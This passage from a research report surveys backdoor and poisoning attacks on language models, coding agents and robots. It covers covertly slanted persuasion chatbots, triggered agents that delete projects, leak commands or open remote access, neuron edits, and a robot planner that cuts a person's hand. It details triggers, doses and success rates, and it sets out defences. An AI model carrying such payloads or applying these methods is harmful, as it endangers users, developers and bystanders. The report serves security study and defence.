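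The chatbots changed voting intentions less in the US than in Canada or Poland. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one, and the corresponding difference for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada, the differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Perhaps Americans had already heard so much about their candidates that a chatbot could add little.

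The figures above all compare two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so they overstate the effect of a single chatbot. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the standard pro-Poilievre chatbot increased his support by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 points when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence. About a third of the effect on voters remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

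### Users who do not know about the slant

Volunteers in the election trials knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects may not be the same in real politics (Nature Asia, 2025). Users of a poisoned model would not have this warning. The closest trial to their situation is by Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave each of 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants knew only that they would use AI models to complete some tasks.

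In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final one. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from those made by people who talked to the neutral chatbot. Participants sent only about five messages on average. The study had no follow-up, so it is unclear how long the influence lasted.

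In the other task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure political subjects. On subjects that liberals usually support, even the neutral chatbot made members of both parties more supportive, and the liberal chatbot had no further effect. A clean model can evidently have its own slant, so the harm from a poisoned model is only the slant it adds.

Recognising the slant did not seem to protect people. About 54% of those with a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was biased, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. In one comparison, among Democrats, participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected, and the budget task showed weaker signs of the same pattern. Fisher and colleagues suggest that AI education could help, but the evidence is slight because the groups were small and people who know about AI may differ from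 others in ways that also make them harder to persuade.

Explicit warnings worked much better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them saw live warnings that named the manipulative tactic in a reply, highlighted the relevant words and explained what hidden aim the tactic might serve. Their beliefs shifted towards the chatbot's aim 78% less than those of people who saw no warnings. The warnings may have helped when noticing the bias did not, because a vague sense that a chatbot is biased doesn't tell people which advice to discount.

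The trial's result is hard to apply to poisoned models for two reasons. Every participant had a manipulative chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how often false warnings would put people off good advice from an honest one. The warning system also checked for tactics such as flattery and appeals to authority, but Fisher and colleagues found that their slanted chatbots used about the same mix of persuasion techniques as the neutral one. The chatbots differed in emphasis, with the conservative one stressing safety and security and the liberal one fairness. A system that checks for tactics could easily miss that kind of slant.

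Chatbots with hidden aims can also sway personal decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed purchases or personal conflicts with an AI agent. Agents with a covert aim influenced people's decisions, and giving an agent established psychological tactics made little difference to that influence. An attacker may therefore need to plant only the aim, without adding instructions on how to manipulate people.

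### From a poisoned model to a changed mind

None of these persuasion trials tested a triggered model on people. The researchers' instructions gave the chatbot the same aim throughout the conversation. The closest known work is a study by Oh and colleagues, who tested software developers with poisoned coding assistants.

With a topic trigger, it may not matter much whether the slant comes from an instruction or from the weights, because users see only the text. Someone who asks about Joe Biden gets a slanted answer either way. The most effective method in the experiments of Das and colleagues trains a model to answer as though its prompt contained an instruction to be negative. It is still unknown whether a poisoned model's answers are as persuasive as those of an instructed one. GPT-5-nano judged the answers in those experiments, and a model's judgement is a poor substitute for a test on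 people. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured how 1,035 conversations with chatbots that had hidden aims changed people's beliefs. When they asked leading models to predict these changes, the correlation with the real ones was only about 0.3 to 0.5, and some models consistently predicted too much or too little change.

Exposure would also differ. Volunteers in the British trial spent nine minutes on one issue, whereas someone using a chatbot at work might read one slanted answer and move on, so the 200-word message is a better guide. If a slanted answer moves opinions by 6 points on a 100-point scale and 40% of this remains after a month, the lasting effect is 2.4 points. If only half of the relevant answers are slanted, the average falls to 1.2 points. Even this could be too high, because the 40% comes from conversations rather than single messages.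 The message was also openly persuasive, and an attacker who wants to avoid notice would use a milder slant.

The trials tested only one or two sessions, but people may return to the same chatbot for months. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. That figure reflects repeated viewing of a channel people chose, so it shows that a steady slant can matter but doesn't measure how much a chatbot's would. Repetition also depends on people's interest in the subject, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot outside a paid survey.

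Average shifts in opinion are of little use for predicting how one targeted person would respond to an attack. Suppose a doctor has relied on a medical model for months and found it accurate, and then a trigger makes it recommend the wrong drug. The doctor might trust the answer because of that record, or might know enough to reject it. The adapter experiments show only that the model would make the recommendation. The persuasion trials can't show which response is more likely, because their participants had no history with the chatbot.

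A trial could test this by letting volunteers use a reliable model for some weeks before a trigger appears, but this would require deceiving them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a field experiment in which 34 AI personas posted more than 1,500 comments over four months, with replies tailored to each user's inferred age, ethnicity and politics. The users had not consented, and both they and the moderators objected when they found out. Fisher and colleagues avoided this problem by getting consent to a study of AI models and choosing fairly neutral subjects. At the end they told participants about the possible bias and offered them the chance to withdraw, which nobody took. The same safeguards would suit a trial of a triggered model with a harmless payload, such as a preference for one fictional product over another.

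## Experiments on sabotage through coding assistants and software agents

An agent is a model plus a program, such as Claude Code or Codex, that gives the model tools for reading and editing files and running commands. When the model writes a request in the right format (a tool call), the program carries it out, returns the result and waits for the next request. This can go on for dozens of steps with nobody watching. The program often has the same permissions as the person who started it, so a payload written as a tool call can delete anything that person can delete and send out anything they can read.

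A coding assistant can also do harm more slowly, by adding something to the code it writes that takes effect when someone runs the finished software.

Hu and colleagues planted a harmful command using only text in the pretraining data. Most other experiments on agents let the attacker control the fine-tuning or the finished model, which makes the attack much easier.

### An extra line in the Linux kernel

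In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, of the security company AISLE, fine-tuned five open-weight models to add a harmless line of code whenever they edited the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The line only printed a short message to the system log. The models came from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM and had between 8 billion and 117 billion parameters. They learned to recognise kernel code from its file paths and style, so no trigger phrase was needed. Their training also included bug fixes in similar code from other projects, without the extra line, so that they would add it only to Linux code.

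Mada then gave each model 941 bug-fixing tasks. All five models added the line in each of the 613 tasks with kernel code and in none of the other 328, some of which used code from other operating systems' kernels. They also fixed the bug correctly every time. The line typically appeared four lines into a function, where it looked like leftover debugging output. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor, and the computing cost was about $30.

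The perfect scores partly reflect an easy test. Only four files were absent from training, although 463 of the kernel tasks used them. The two example functions that Mada published are six lines long, and each task asked for one edit from one prompt, without searching through a project. The absence of false triggers in 328 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, which would be noticeable in a popular coding assistant.

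A fixed line is easier to learn than a security flaw that has to fit the surrounding code. Mada says a model could learn to insert complex vulnerabilities but did not test this. Hu and colleagues list it as an open question for backdoors planted during pretraining.

AISLE has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a security product that customers can run on their own premises with a model of their choice, and Mada's article ends by promoting the product. But others have made similar backdoors. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a coding model that adds a malicious script to web pages. Training it took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes. The same method produced an email filter that classified every message from the attacker's domain as safe.

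### Harmful commands from coding agents

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern University and Microsoft, tested longer tasks in which an agent has to explore a project. They fine-tuned two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They gave the models one of three payloads:

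- deleting the project's files, which ends the task
- changing the user's settings so that the machine sends every command to the attacker
- opening the machine to remote control

With the last two, the agent continues its task. In the team's example, its final reply describes only the work the user asked for.

The team tested the agents on five public software projects that had not appeared in training, using routine requests such as summarising the project. The trigger was a keyword hidden in a filename or inside a file, so the agent came across it while working. With the largest amount of poisoned data, the attack's average success rate ranged from 84.1% to 94.8% across the two models and three payloads. After a further round of training, the rate for the smaller model reached 96.2%.

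These rates leave out runs in which the agent never saw the trigger. In the condition with the 94.8% rate, for example, the agent missed the trigger in 10 of 100 runs, and the attack succeeded in 85. An attacker who hides a trigger in a project can't be sure the agent will open the file that contains it.

False triggers were rare. The team tested 12 combinations of model, payload and dose, running each 100 times without the trigger, and 11 produced no false triggers. In the other, the larger model opened the machine to remote control five times, always on the same project. A developer might never notice an accidental remote connection, though a project wiped by mistake would be hard to miss.

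The backdoor's success rate also depended on the agent program. The poisoned training examples came from Claude Code, where the command-leaking payload succeeded in 97.0% of runs with the smaller model and 91.0% with the larger. In Pi, an open-source program with a similar tool for running commands, the rates were 74.0% and 77.0%. They fell to 37.3% and 63.0% in Codex, which expects commands in a different format.

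An attacker can exploit this dependence. The team trained versions that responded to the trigger only if the program offered a particular tool found in Claude Code. These worked 62.8% and 95.0% of the time when the tool was present, and never when the team removed it or switched to Pi. A company that tests a model in one program and uses it in another could therefore miss the backdoor.

Poisoning made both models worse at ordinary coding, and the team used a short round of reinforcement learning to repair this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and then recovered to 40.9%. On a second test, which measures work in a command-line terminal, the smaller model scored 35.6% after the reinforcement learning, compared with 31.0% for the clean model.

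The larger model did not recover as well. Its SWE-bench score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still only 47.3% after the repair. Much of this loss came from tasks that ran out of time. Excluding those tasks, it scored 57.9%, against 59.2% for the clean model. Someone comparing it with the original would notice that it was slower, but would have no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

### Why agents took more work to poison

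Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models. With about 240 poisoned examples, or one for every ten clean ones, their attack never succeeded on unfamiliar projects. With about 600, it succeeded 32.7% to 63.4% of the time, and reaching the high rates above took about 1,200. By comparison, Sanderson and colleagues needed only 90 examples to make chat models comply with most harmful requests that contained a trigger.

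The attack also relied on the model's written reasoning. Before issuing the harmful command, the poisoned model writes that the trigger is present. When the team left these statements out of the training examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and to zero for the larger. Anyone who reads the reasoning could therefore catch this backdoor. But the team cites other research in which poisoned models produced harmless-looking reasoning, so this safeguard is only partial.

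Mada's perfect scores from a single round of fine-tuning are consistent with this, because the kernel tasks asked for one edit in a format the models had practised. The backdoors of Syros and colleagues also worked 85.9% to 100% of the time on tasks similar to those in training, even with the 600-example dose. They were harder to get working in projects the model had never seen, where an agent may read many files before it reaches the trigger. Syros and colleagues expect this to become easier as coding tools and open models improve.

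### Poisoned recordings of agents at work

Companies often train agents on recordings of other agents doing similar jobs. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker could exploit this, testing three points of entry. They used customer-service and web-browsing agents, not coding agents. The compromised agents sent a customer's details, or a description of the user's task, to the attacker's server.

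**Supplying training data.** The customer-service agent leaked data in 97.1% of triggered tasks when 100 poisoned recordings were added to 4,000 clean ones. The rate was 1.0% with 80 poisoned recordings and zero with 40. The web agent leaked data 99.1% of the time with 454 poisoned examples, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

The threshold is so steep that a filter that caught 20 of the 100 poisoned recordings would nearly disable the attack, unless the attacker supplied extra ones. None of the four safety models tested as filters caught that large a share. The best of them caught 7.8% of the poisoned customer-service recordings and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, mainly because the clean recordings contained addresses and card numbers.

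To test what happens when an attacker publishes a poisoned model, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, as a developer might do after downloading one. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in customer service tasks and 100% of the time in web tasks. Zhan and colleagues, however, found that ordinary fine-tuning greatly weakened a coding agent's backdoor. The high poison rates that Boisvert and colleagues used, 25% and 50%, may explain some of the difference.

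Some developers have a capable "teacher" model use websites and tools, then train a cheaper model on recordings of what it did. An attacker who controls one of those pages or tools can hide instructions there. If the teacher follows them, the recording of its misbehaviour goes into the training data, so the attacker can poison the dataset without needing direct access to it.

After training on such recordings, the customer-service agent obeyed the same hidden instructions 100% of the time, up from 17%, and the web agent's rate rose from 41% to about 92%. The trigger in these tests was the text of the instructions, so the attacker would have to plant that text again wherever the finished agent works. The training mostly made the agents much more vulnerable to one particular prompt injection.

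These recordings are also easier to filter because they contain the hidden instructions. One safety model caught 69.3% of the poisoned web recordings with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues still consider the attack realistic because nearly 400 of the 1,242 recordings would remain. In their direct attack on the web agent, the attack had only begun to work with 225 examples and worked almost perfectly with 454, so it is unclear how well it would work with nearly 400.

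The team used only supervised fine-tuning. They predicted that reinforcement learning would not remove the backdoors, because it rewards finishing the task and the poisoned agents do finish it. Syros and colleagues later found that the backdoors in their coding agents did survive reinforcement learning. In the larger model, the success rate was 84.1% before it and 83.8% afterwards.

### Editing a handful of neurons

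An attacker can also create a backdoor without retraining the model. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that responds to certain patterns in the input and influences the output. Some neurons are almost never active. In the Microsoft paper *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues rewrote a few of these dormant neurons. When the trigger is present, the first edited neuron forces the model to write the first token of a command, the next neuron forces the second, and so on, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons.

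The team edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model made for command-line work. The command appeared in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the ordinary ones. The researchers describe two larger models as equally vulnerable, but in one of them, with 27 billion parameters, the attack succeeded only 51.0% of the time when they used 23 examples to fit the edit and 83.7% when they used about 2,400.

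The trigger can be ordinary text, such as a date or an error message. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an agent was repairing a server. The agent worked normally for three steps, but when it received a "connection refused" error, it downloaded and ran a script from outside. Since this error is common, the backdoor would activate for many people who were not targets.

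Zeng and colleagues say that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, found the central idea on its own in February 2026. According to TechRadar, a researcher had asked it to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. Finding a new attack of this kind may therefore take less expertise than it used to.

To use the method, an attacker must be able to change the model's files, either by publishing an altered copy or by getting into a company's systems. A victim who has a trusted copy of the original can detect even a tiny edit by comparing the weights. Zeng and colleagues also tested automated checks that work without an original, and these flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones.

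### The attacks compared

In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten malicious training examples to make an open-weight model run remote code, for less than $100. This is one of the cheapest demonstrations and the least documented. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, gives the cost and the number of examples but no trigger, success rate or false-trigger rate. Ten examples is far fewer than the 80 that barely worked for Boisvert and colleagues. Both results could be right, because the number needed varies with the model, the task and the training settings.

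| Study | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Payload | Success | False triggers | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mada | Fine-tuning | Linux kernel code | Inert extra line | 100% | 0 in 328 tasks | About $30 |
| Syros and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Keyword in a file or filename | Deleting files, leaking commands or allowing remote control | Up to 96.2% | 0% in most tests, 5% at worst | About 1,200 poisoned examples and up to four graphics processors at a time |
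| Boisvert and colleagues, direct | Part of the training data | Text in a tool's output or on a web page | Leaking user data | 97.1% (customer service) | Not measured | 100 poisoned recordings |
| Boisvert and colleagues, indirect | A page or tool used while recording | Hidden instructions | Leaking user data | 92–100% | Not measured | 200 to 1,242 poisoned recordings |
| Zeng and colleagues | The model's files | Ordinary text, such as a date | Running the attacker's script | 98.8% (8 billion parameters), 51.0–83.7% (27 billion) | None seen | Six or seven edited neurons |
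| Paxton-Fear, in ThreatCluster | Fine-tuning | Not given | Running remote code | Not given | Not given | Under $100, ten examples |
| Hu and colleagues | Text in the pretraining data | File path with a company's name | Running the attacker's script | 92.7% (at least once in 32 attempts) | At most 0.06% | About 500,000 documents |

The success rates can't be ranked against each other because the studies measured them differently. Mada counted single edits, Syros and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent saw the trigger, and Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts. The last column is easier to interpret. Someone who controls the fine-tuning or the finished model needs little money and at most a few hundred examples for most of these attacks, whereas someone who can only publish text needs a huge number of documents.

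### What permissions can limit

Syros and colleagues describe a poisoned agent's permissions as the only limit on the damage it can do. Their three payloads need different permissions. To leak the user's commands, the agent has to change a settings file outside the project, and the machine has to send data to an outside address. To allow remote control, the machine has to accept a connection from outside. An agent confined to one project folder, on a machine with no outside network access, could do neither. It could still delete the project, because it needs permission to edit those files to do its job, but a backup stored elsewhere would limit the loss.

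Hu and colleagues recommend restrictions of this kind, along with lists of permitted commands and human confirmation of risky ones. These measures work even if no one knows the trigger, which matters most when the trigger is something ordinary, like a file path, that a company can't remove from the agent's input.

An attacker who expects restrictions on an agent can choose a payload that works within them. Boisvert and colleagues point out that if a company blocks outside connections, a poisoned agent could still delete records, change access rights or send confidential material through an approved email account. A customer-service agent needs some of these permissions to do its job.

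Checking each action is also difficult when harmful actions resemble normal ones. Boisvert and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge the agents' actions, and it caught every leak by the web agent without a false alarm. But it caught none of the leaks by the customer-service agent, which routinely handles personal data, and it flagged 89% of that agent's harmless cases.

Restricting the agent is even less effective against harmful code. A coding agent must be allowed to edit code, and Mada's extra line required no other permission. Once the code is part of a finished product, it runs with that product's permissions, which can be much wider than the agent's. Code in the Linux kernel, for example, controls the whole machine. Isolating the agent would not prevent this kind of sabotage, so the main protection is to review and test the code before release.

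### Adoption, approval and code review

None of these studies measured whether anyone would adopt the poisoned model. Syros and colleagues never uploaded theirs to a public hub. They suggest that a model that beats the original on coding tests would attract users, which is plausible, but it would also compete with thousands of others.

The experiments also excluded sessions in which a person steps in while the agent is working, so they give no estimate of how often a person would catch the payload. Many developers approve commands one at a time, and some would surely stop an agent that tried to delete a project while summarising it, but others approve commands out of habit.

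It is just as uncertain whether code review would catch the backdoor. Mada argues that a reviewer who only checks whether the bug is fixed would accept the patch, but the test included no reviewers. A backdoor that works every time also gives reviewers many chances to notice it. If they overlooked the extra line nine times out of ten, the chance that nobody had noticed it after 20 kernel patches would be 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. An attacker could reduce the chance of discovery by limiting the backdoor to a single file.

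Even a reviewer who finds a planted flaw may not recognise it as sabotage. A log message announcing a hack would alert them, but a missing security check looks like an ordinary mistake, and models not known to be poisoned also write unsafe code. The reviewer might correct the flaw and keep using the poisoned model.

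## Experiments on robots, vehicles and infrastructure controls

When a poisoned model controls a machine, the attacker may be able to trigger a physical movement. Researchers have tested this with household robots, walking robots, robot arms and vehicles. Most of the tests ran in simulators, and the rest used small robots in laboratories. None involved a power grid or a network intrusion detector.

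### A household robot with a poisoned planner

A task planner turns a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps for a robot. Robotics companies can use a general language model on a central server for this and adapt it with a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers sent with every request. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) put a backdoor in the soft prompt. The language model's weights were unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal the backdoor.

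The Binghamton University team tested seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters on household tasks. In the main example, a trigger word in the request made the planner tell the robot to find a knife, pick it up and cut a person's hand. The attack success rate, which counts a plan with two of the three harmful steps as two-thirds of a success, was 97.3% to 100%. Even at 97.3%, at least 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps. Without a trigger, harmful steps almost never appeared.

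An attacker can plant several triggers and switch between them if someone discovers one, but using several can make the backdoor respond to other words too. When the team planted ten triggers taken from earlier research or picked at random, an unrelated word in the same position set off the payload 71.6% of the time. Choosing the triggers by optimisation reduced the rate to 2.5%.

The team also ran plans generated without the trigger for six tasks in a household simulator. The poisoned planners completed 44.5% to 70.7% of them on average, depending on the model, compared with 37.4% to 68.8% for clean planners. A customer would therefore see no loss of quality, although planners that fail this often are not ready for most homes.

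The team ran a physical demonstration with a robot arm on a wheeled base, a toy knife and a toy hand. When they asked the robot to serve an apple and included a trigger in the request, it made a cutting motion on the hand. They report no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that a robot can carry out such a plan.

In *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026), Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and might use one trained by a third party. An attacker who supplied the model would still have to get the trigger word into a request, and doing that in a private home is much harder than sending an email to a company.

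### Checking the plan before the robot moves

The same group developed *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence in which a second, trusted language model checks the robot's plan. Some harmful plans consist of steps that look harmless on their own, such as putting medicine in a box and later throwing the box away. The second model therefore examines the plan one step at a time. *PROTEA* first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then updates that description after every step.

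The researchers tested PROTEA on harmless household plans and on versions into which they had inserted harmful behaviours, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on. The table compares PROTEA with showing the judge the whole plan at once.

| Judge model | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, whole plan | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
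| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these three models, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans than the simpler check and raised more false alarms. The judges sometimes flagged a robot merely for approaching a rubbish bin. PROTEA helped three other models, which had caught only 50.7% to 78.7% of harmful plans when they were given the whole plan at once. The improvement was largest when the harmful steps were scattered through a long plan.

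False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where almost every plan is harmless. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 3% of harmless ones. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, the judge will raise over 300 false alarms for every harmful plan it catches, and the owner may well switch it off.

Altaweel and colleagues inserted the harmful steps themselves and did not test PROTEA on the output of a poisoned planner. None of their six categories of harm covers cutting or hitting a person. The knife plan would probably be easy to catch because the harm is explicit, but an attacker who expected a judge to check the plan could choose something less obvious.

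### Triggers in the robot's own state

A trigger word leaves evidence in the request. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2025) instead used a sequence of three of the robot's own recent movements as the trigger. The backdoor is a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model and that the customer may never see. Like the altered chat template described earlier, it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

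The team tested three language models with 27 to 72 billion parameters on three simulated four-legged robots. Each robot had four minutes to leave a room. After its twentieth step, the researchers inserted the trigger sequence into its record of past actions, and the model responded with a command to stop. The robot failed to leave in 269 of 270 trials. In the other trial, the robot started so close to a door that it got out before the trigger appeared.

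Without the trigger, the robots left the room in 240 of 270 trials. The team did not run the same trials with a clean system prompt, so it is unclear whether the hidden rule contributed to the 30 failures.

The experiment also doesn't show how often a robot would perform the trigger sequence by itself. If it chose among six actions at random, any given sequence of three would come up about once every 216 steps. An attacker would need a sequence that a navigating robot rarely performs, and would then have little control over when the attack happened. Obidov and colleagues suggest that operators could periodically clear the robot's record of past actions, though this may make the robot worse at long tasks.

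A backdoor triggered by a robot's state can also be built into the model's weights. *State Backdoor* (2026) describes a robot arm that fails at tasks such as placing a block in a cup when it starts from a slightly altered position. Nothing unusual appears in front of the camera, but someone has to put the arm in that position.

### Robot arms that respond to an object

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and directly produces a robot's movements. Developers train it on demonstrations, recordings of a robot doing a task correctly. An attacker can add demonstrations in which a certain object is present and the robot does something else.

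In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the demonstrations for four such models. The attack was meant to make the robot ignore its instruction when the trigger object was in view, pick up that object and place it on a plate. In simulation, the robot completed this whole sequence 78.2% of the time on average. Success on ordinary tasks fell by 3.8 percentage points.

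They then tested one model on a small physical arm, with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks. The trigger was an extra blue cup. With the cup present, the arm put it on the plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed at its instructed task in 72. Without the cup, the poisoned model succeeded in 48 of 80 trials and a clean one in 50, a difference too small for a user to notice. Because even the clean model failed in 30 trials, a user would also expect the arm to go wrong often.

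The attack is harder than its low poisoning rate suggests, because Huang and colleagues had full access to the model and controlled its training. They used the model to optimise the trigger object's colouring, size and position. In one set of simulated tasks, this raised the success rate from 20.4% to 86.4%. With the optimised object but more ordinary training, the rate was 68.8%, so the object's design seems to matter more than control over training. Anyone can do this design work on an open-weight model.

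An earlier attack without it, described in *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), used an ordinary object together with a trigger phrase and poisoned 4% of the demonstrations. In simulation, it steered the model OpenVLA to the attacker's goal about 75% of the time. When Huang and colleagues tried the method on the same model with 1% poisoned data, it worked 10.6% of the time, but they also used a different object and goal. On a physical arm controlled by another model, Li and colleagues' attack succeeded 50% of the time.

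Making a robot fail is easier than making it carry out a chosen task. In the same simulations, most of the backdoors that only disrupted the robot or opened its gripper succeeded over 90% of the time. That may be enough for a saboteur, since a robot that drops a heavy or fragile load can do serious damage.

Further training on clean data weakened Huang and colleagues' backdoor but did not remove it. After 5,000 training steps, the backdoor's success rate in one set of tasks had fallen from 86.4% to 73.4%, and the model's success rate on ordinary tasks had dropped by five percentage points.

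### Driving models

Attackers can also use features of a road scene as triggers. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with a text trigger to attack models that interpret driving scenes. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, the attack had an average success rate of 90% and no false triggers. These results cover only the model's output, and a crash would require further steps.

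In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a pattern of movement by other vehicles. An attacker could supply it by driving that way near the target, without touching the car or the road. The researchers tested five simulated driving agents. Simply adding the trigger manoeuvres to the training data often activated the backdoor when the trigger was absent, perhaps because ordinary traffic sometimes looks similar.

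### From a typed request to a wrong turn

*From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) traces an attack from a typed request to the movement of a small robot car. A language model converts the request into a structured command that specifies a forward speed, a turning rate and a duration. The control software passes any correctly formatted command to the motors.

The researchers trained poisoned adapters for four models, using about 500 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones. The trigger is an ordinary way of referring to the vehicle, so users supply it themselves. When a request to move forward contains the trigger, the model is meant to command a left turn. In the published example, the car turns 90 degrees on the spot instead of driving forward one metre.

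The attack succeeded 83% of the time on average in simulation and on the physical car, and the models handled over 93% of clean requests correctly. An earlier version failed because it poisoned only the model's written plan. The model wrote down the wrong movement but still produced the command the user wanted when the software asked for a structured one. A backdoor therefore has to affect the output that the machine executes.

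Suppose a warehouse vehicle with the same backdoor is carrying a load past a group of workers. Each safeguard in the table checks something different.

| Safeguard | What it checks | Effect on the wrong turn |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the controller | Whether the speed and turning rate are within a safe range | Lets it through, because a normal left turn is within the limits |
| Second model | Whether the command matches the request | Usually blocks it |
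| Human approval | Whether a person agrees with the command | Blocks it if the screen shows the actual command and the person reads it |
| Second sensor | Whether a person or obstacle is in the way | Detects a likely collision, but not a turn into an empty aisle |
| Interlock | Whether the sensor reports that the path is clear | Cuts power to the motors if it isn't, whatever the model commands |

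Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested only the second model, which reduced the attack's success rate from 83% to 20%. It also increased the delay between request and movement from under one second to eight or nine seconds. A parked vehicle can wait that long, but one that keeps moving at one metre per second will travel eight or nine metres before the check finishes.

A 20% success rate is still high for a trigger that users type routinely. If each request is independent, the chance of at least one wrong turn in ten triggered requests is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. But the second model also issues a warning whenever it blocks a command, so there would be about three warnings for every wrong turn that gets through. An operator who investigates the first warning could stop the vehicle before it does damage.

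The interlock is the strongest protection against a collision because it doesn't depend on a language model or on anyone noticing the error. This holds only if its sensor and wiring are separate from the system that the model controls. If the model can switch off the sensor or change the interlock's settings, a single backdoor could cause the error and disable the interlock.

### Power grids and industrial plants

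Operational technology means the computers that run equipment in places such as power stations, water plants and factories. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) offers voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems. CISA, the US agency responsible for cybersecurity and infrastructure, was one of nine agencies from seven countries that published it.

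According to the guidance, small predictive models typically work close to the equipment, on tasks such as balancing loads or detecting faults, while language models typically work in the business network, on data exported from the plant. The agencies recommend sending data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

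In a plant that follows this guidance, a poisoned language model could not open a valve, but it could still give staff bad advice. The agencies recommend that operators check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings. They also want a person involved before an AI system takes active control of equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI fails, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. This fallback weakens if staff rely on the AI and forget how to run the equipment by hand.

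For an attacker, the most useful way to poison a predictive model may be to make it withhold a warning. The guidance includes a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. A poisoned version could fail to flag the warning signs in one generator, and a limit on unsafe commands would not help because the model issues no commands. A poisoned intrusion detector could similarly fail to flag one attacker's traffic. In a power grid, a poisoned demand forecasting model could give a figure that is too low but still plausible. The best safeguard in each case is a second source that doesn't share the model's training data, such as a vibration alarm, another detector or an independent forecast.

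The robot experiments show that someone can insert a harmful physical action into a model, and that a machine will carry it out if nothing stops it. They can't show how likely such an attack is to succeed against a power grid or industrial plant. The experiments used language and vision models, whereas a grid or plant model may work only with sensor readings, so an attacker would need a trigger that appears in those readings. Whether a real plant would fail depends mostly on its other protections, which the test robots largely lacked.

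An operator may not know which of its devices contain an AI model. According to CISA and its partners, some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise operators to require suppliers to disclose any built-in AI features, explain where the models come from and provide a way to disable the features.

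## Tests of released models for code that worsens with the customer named

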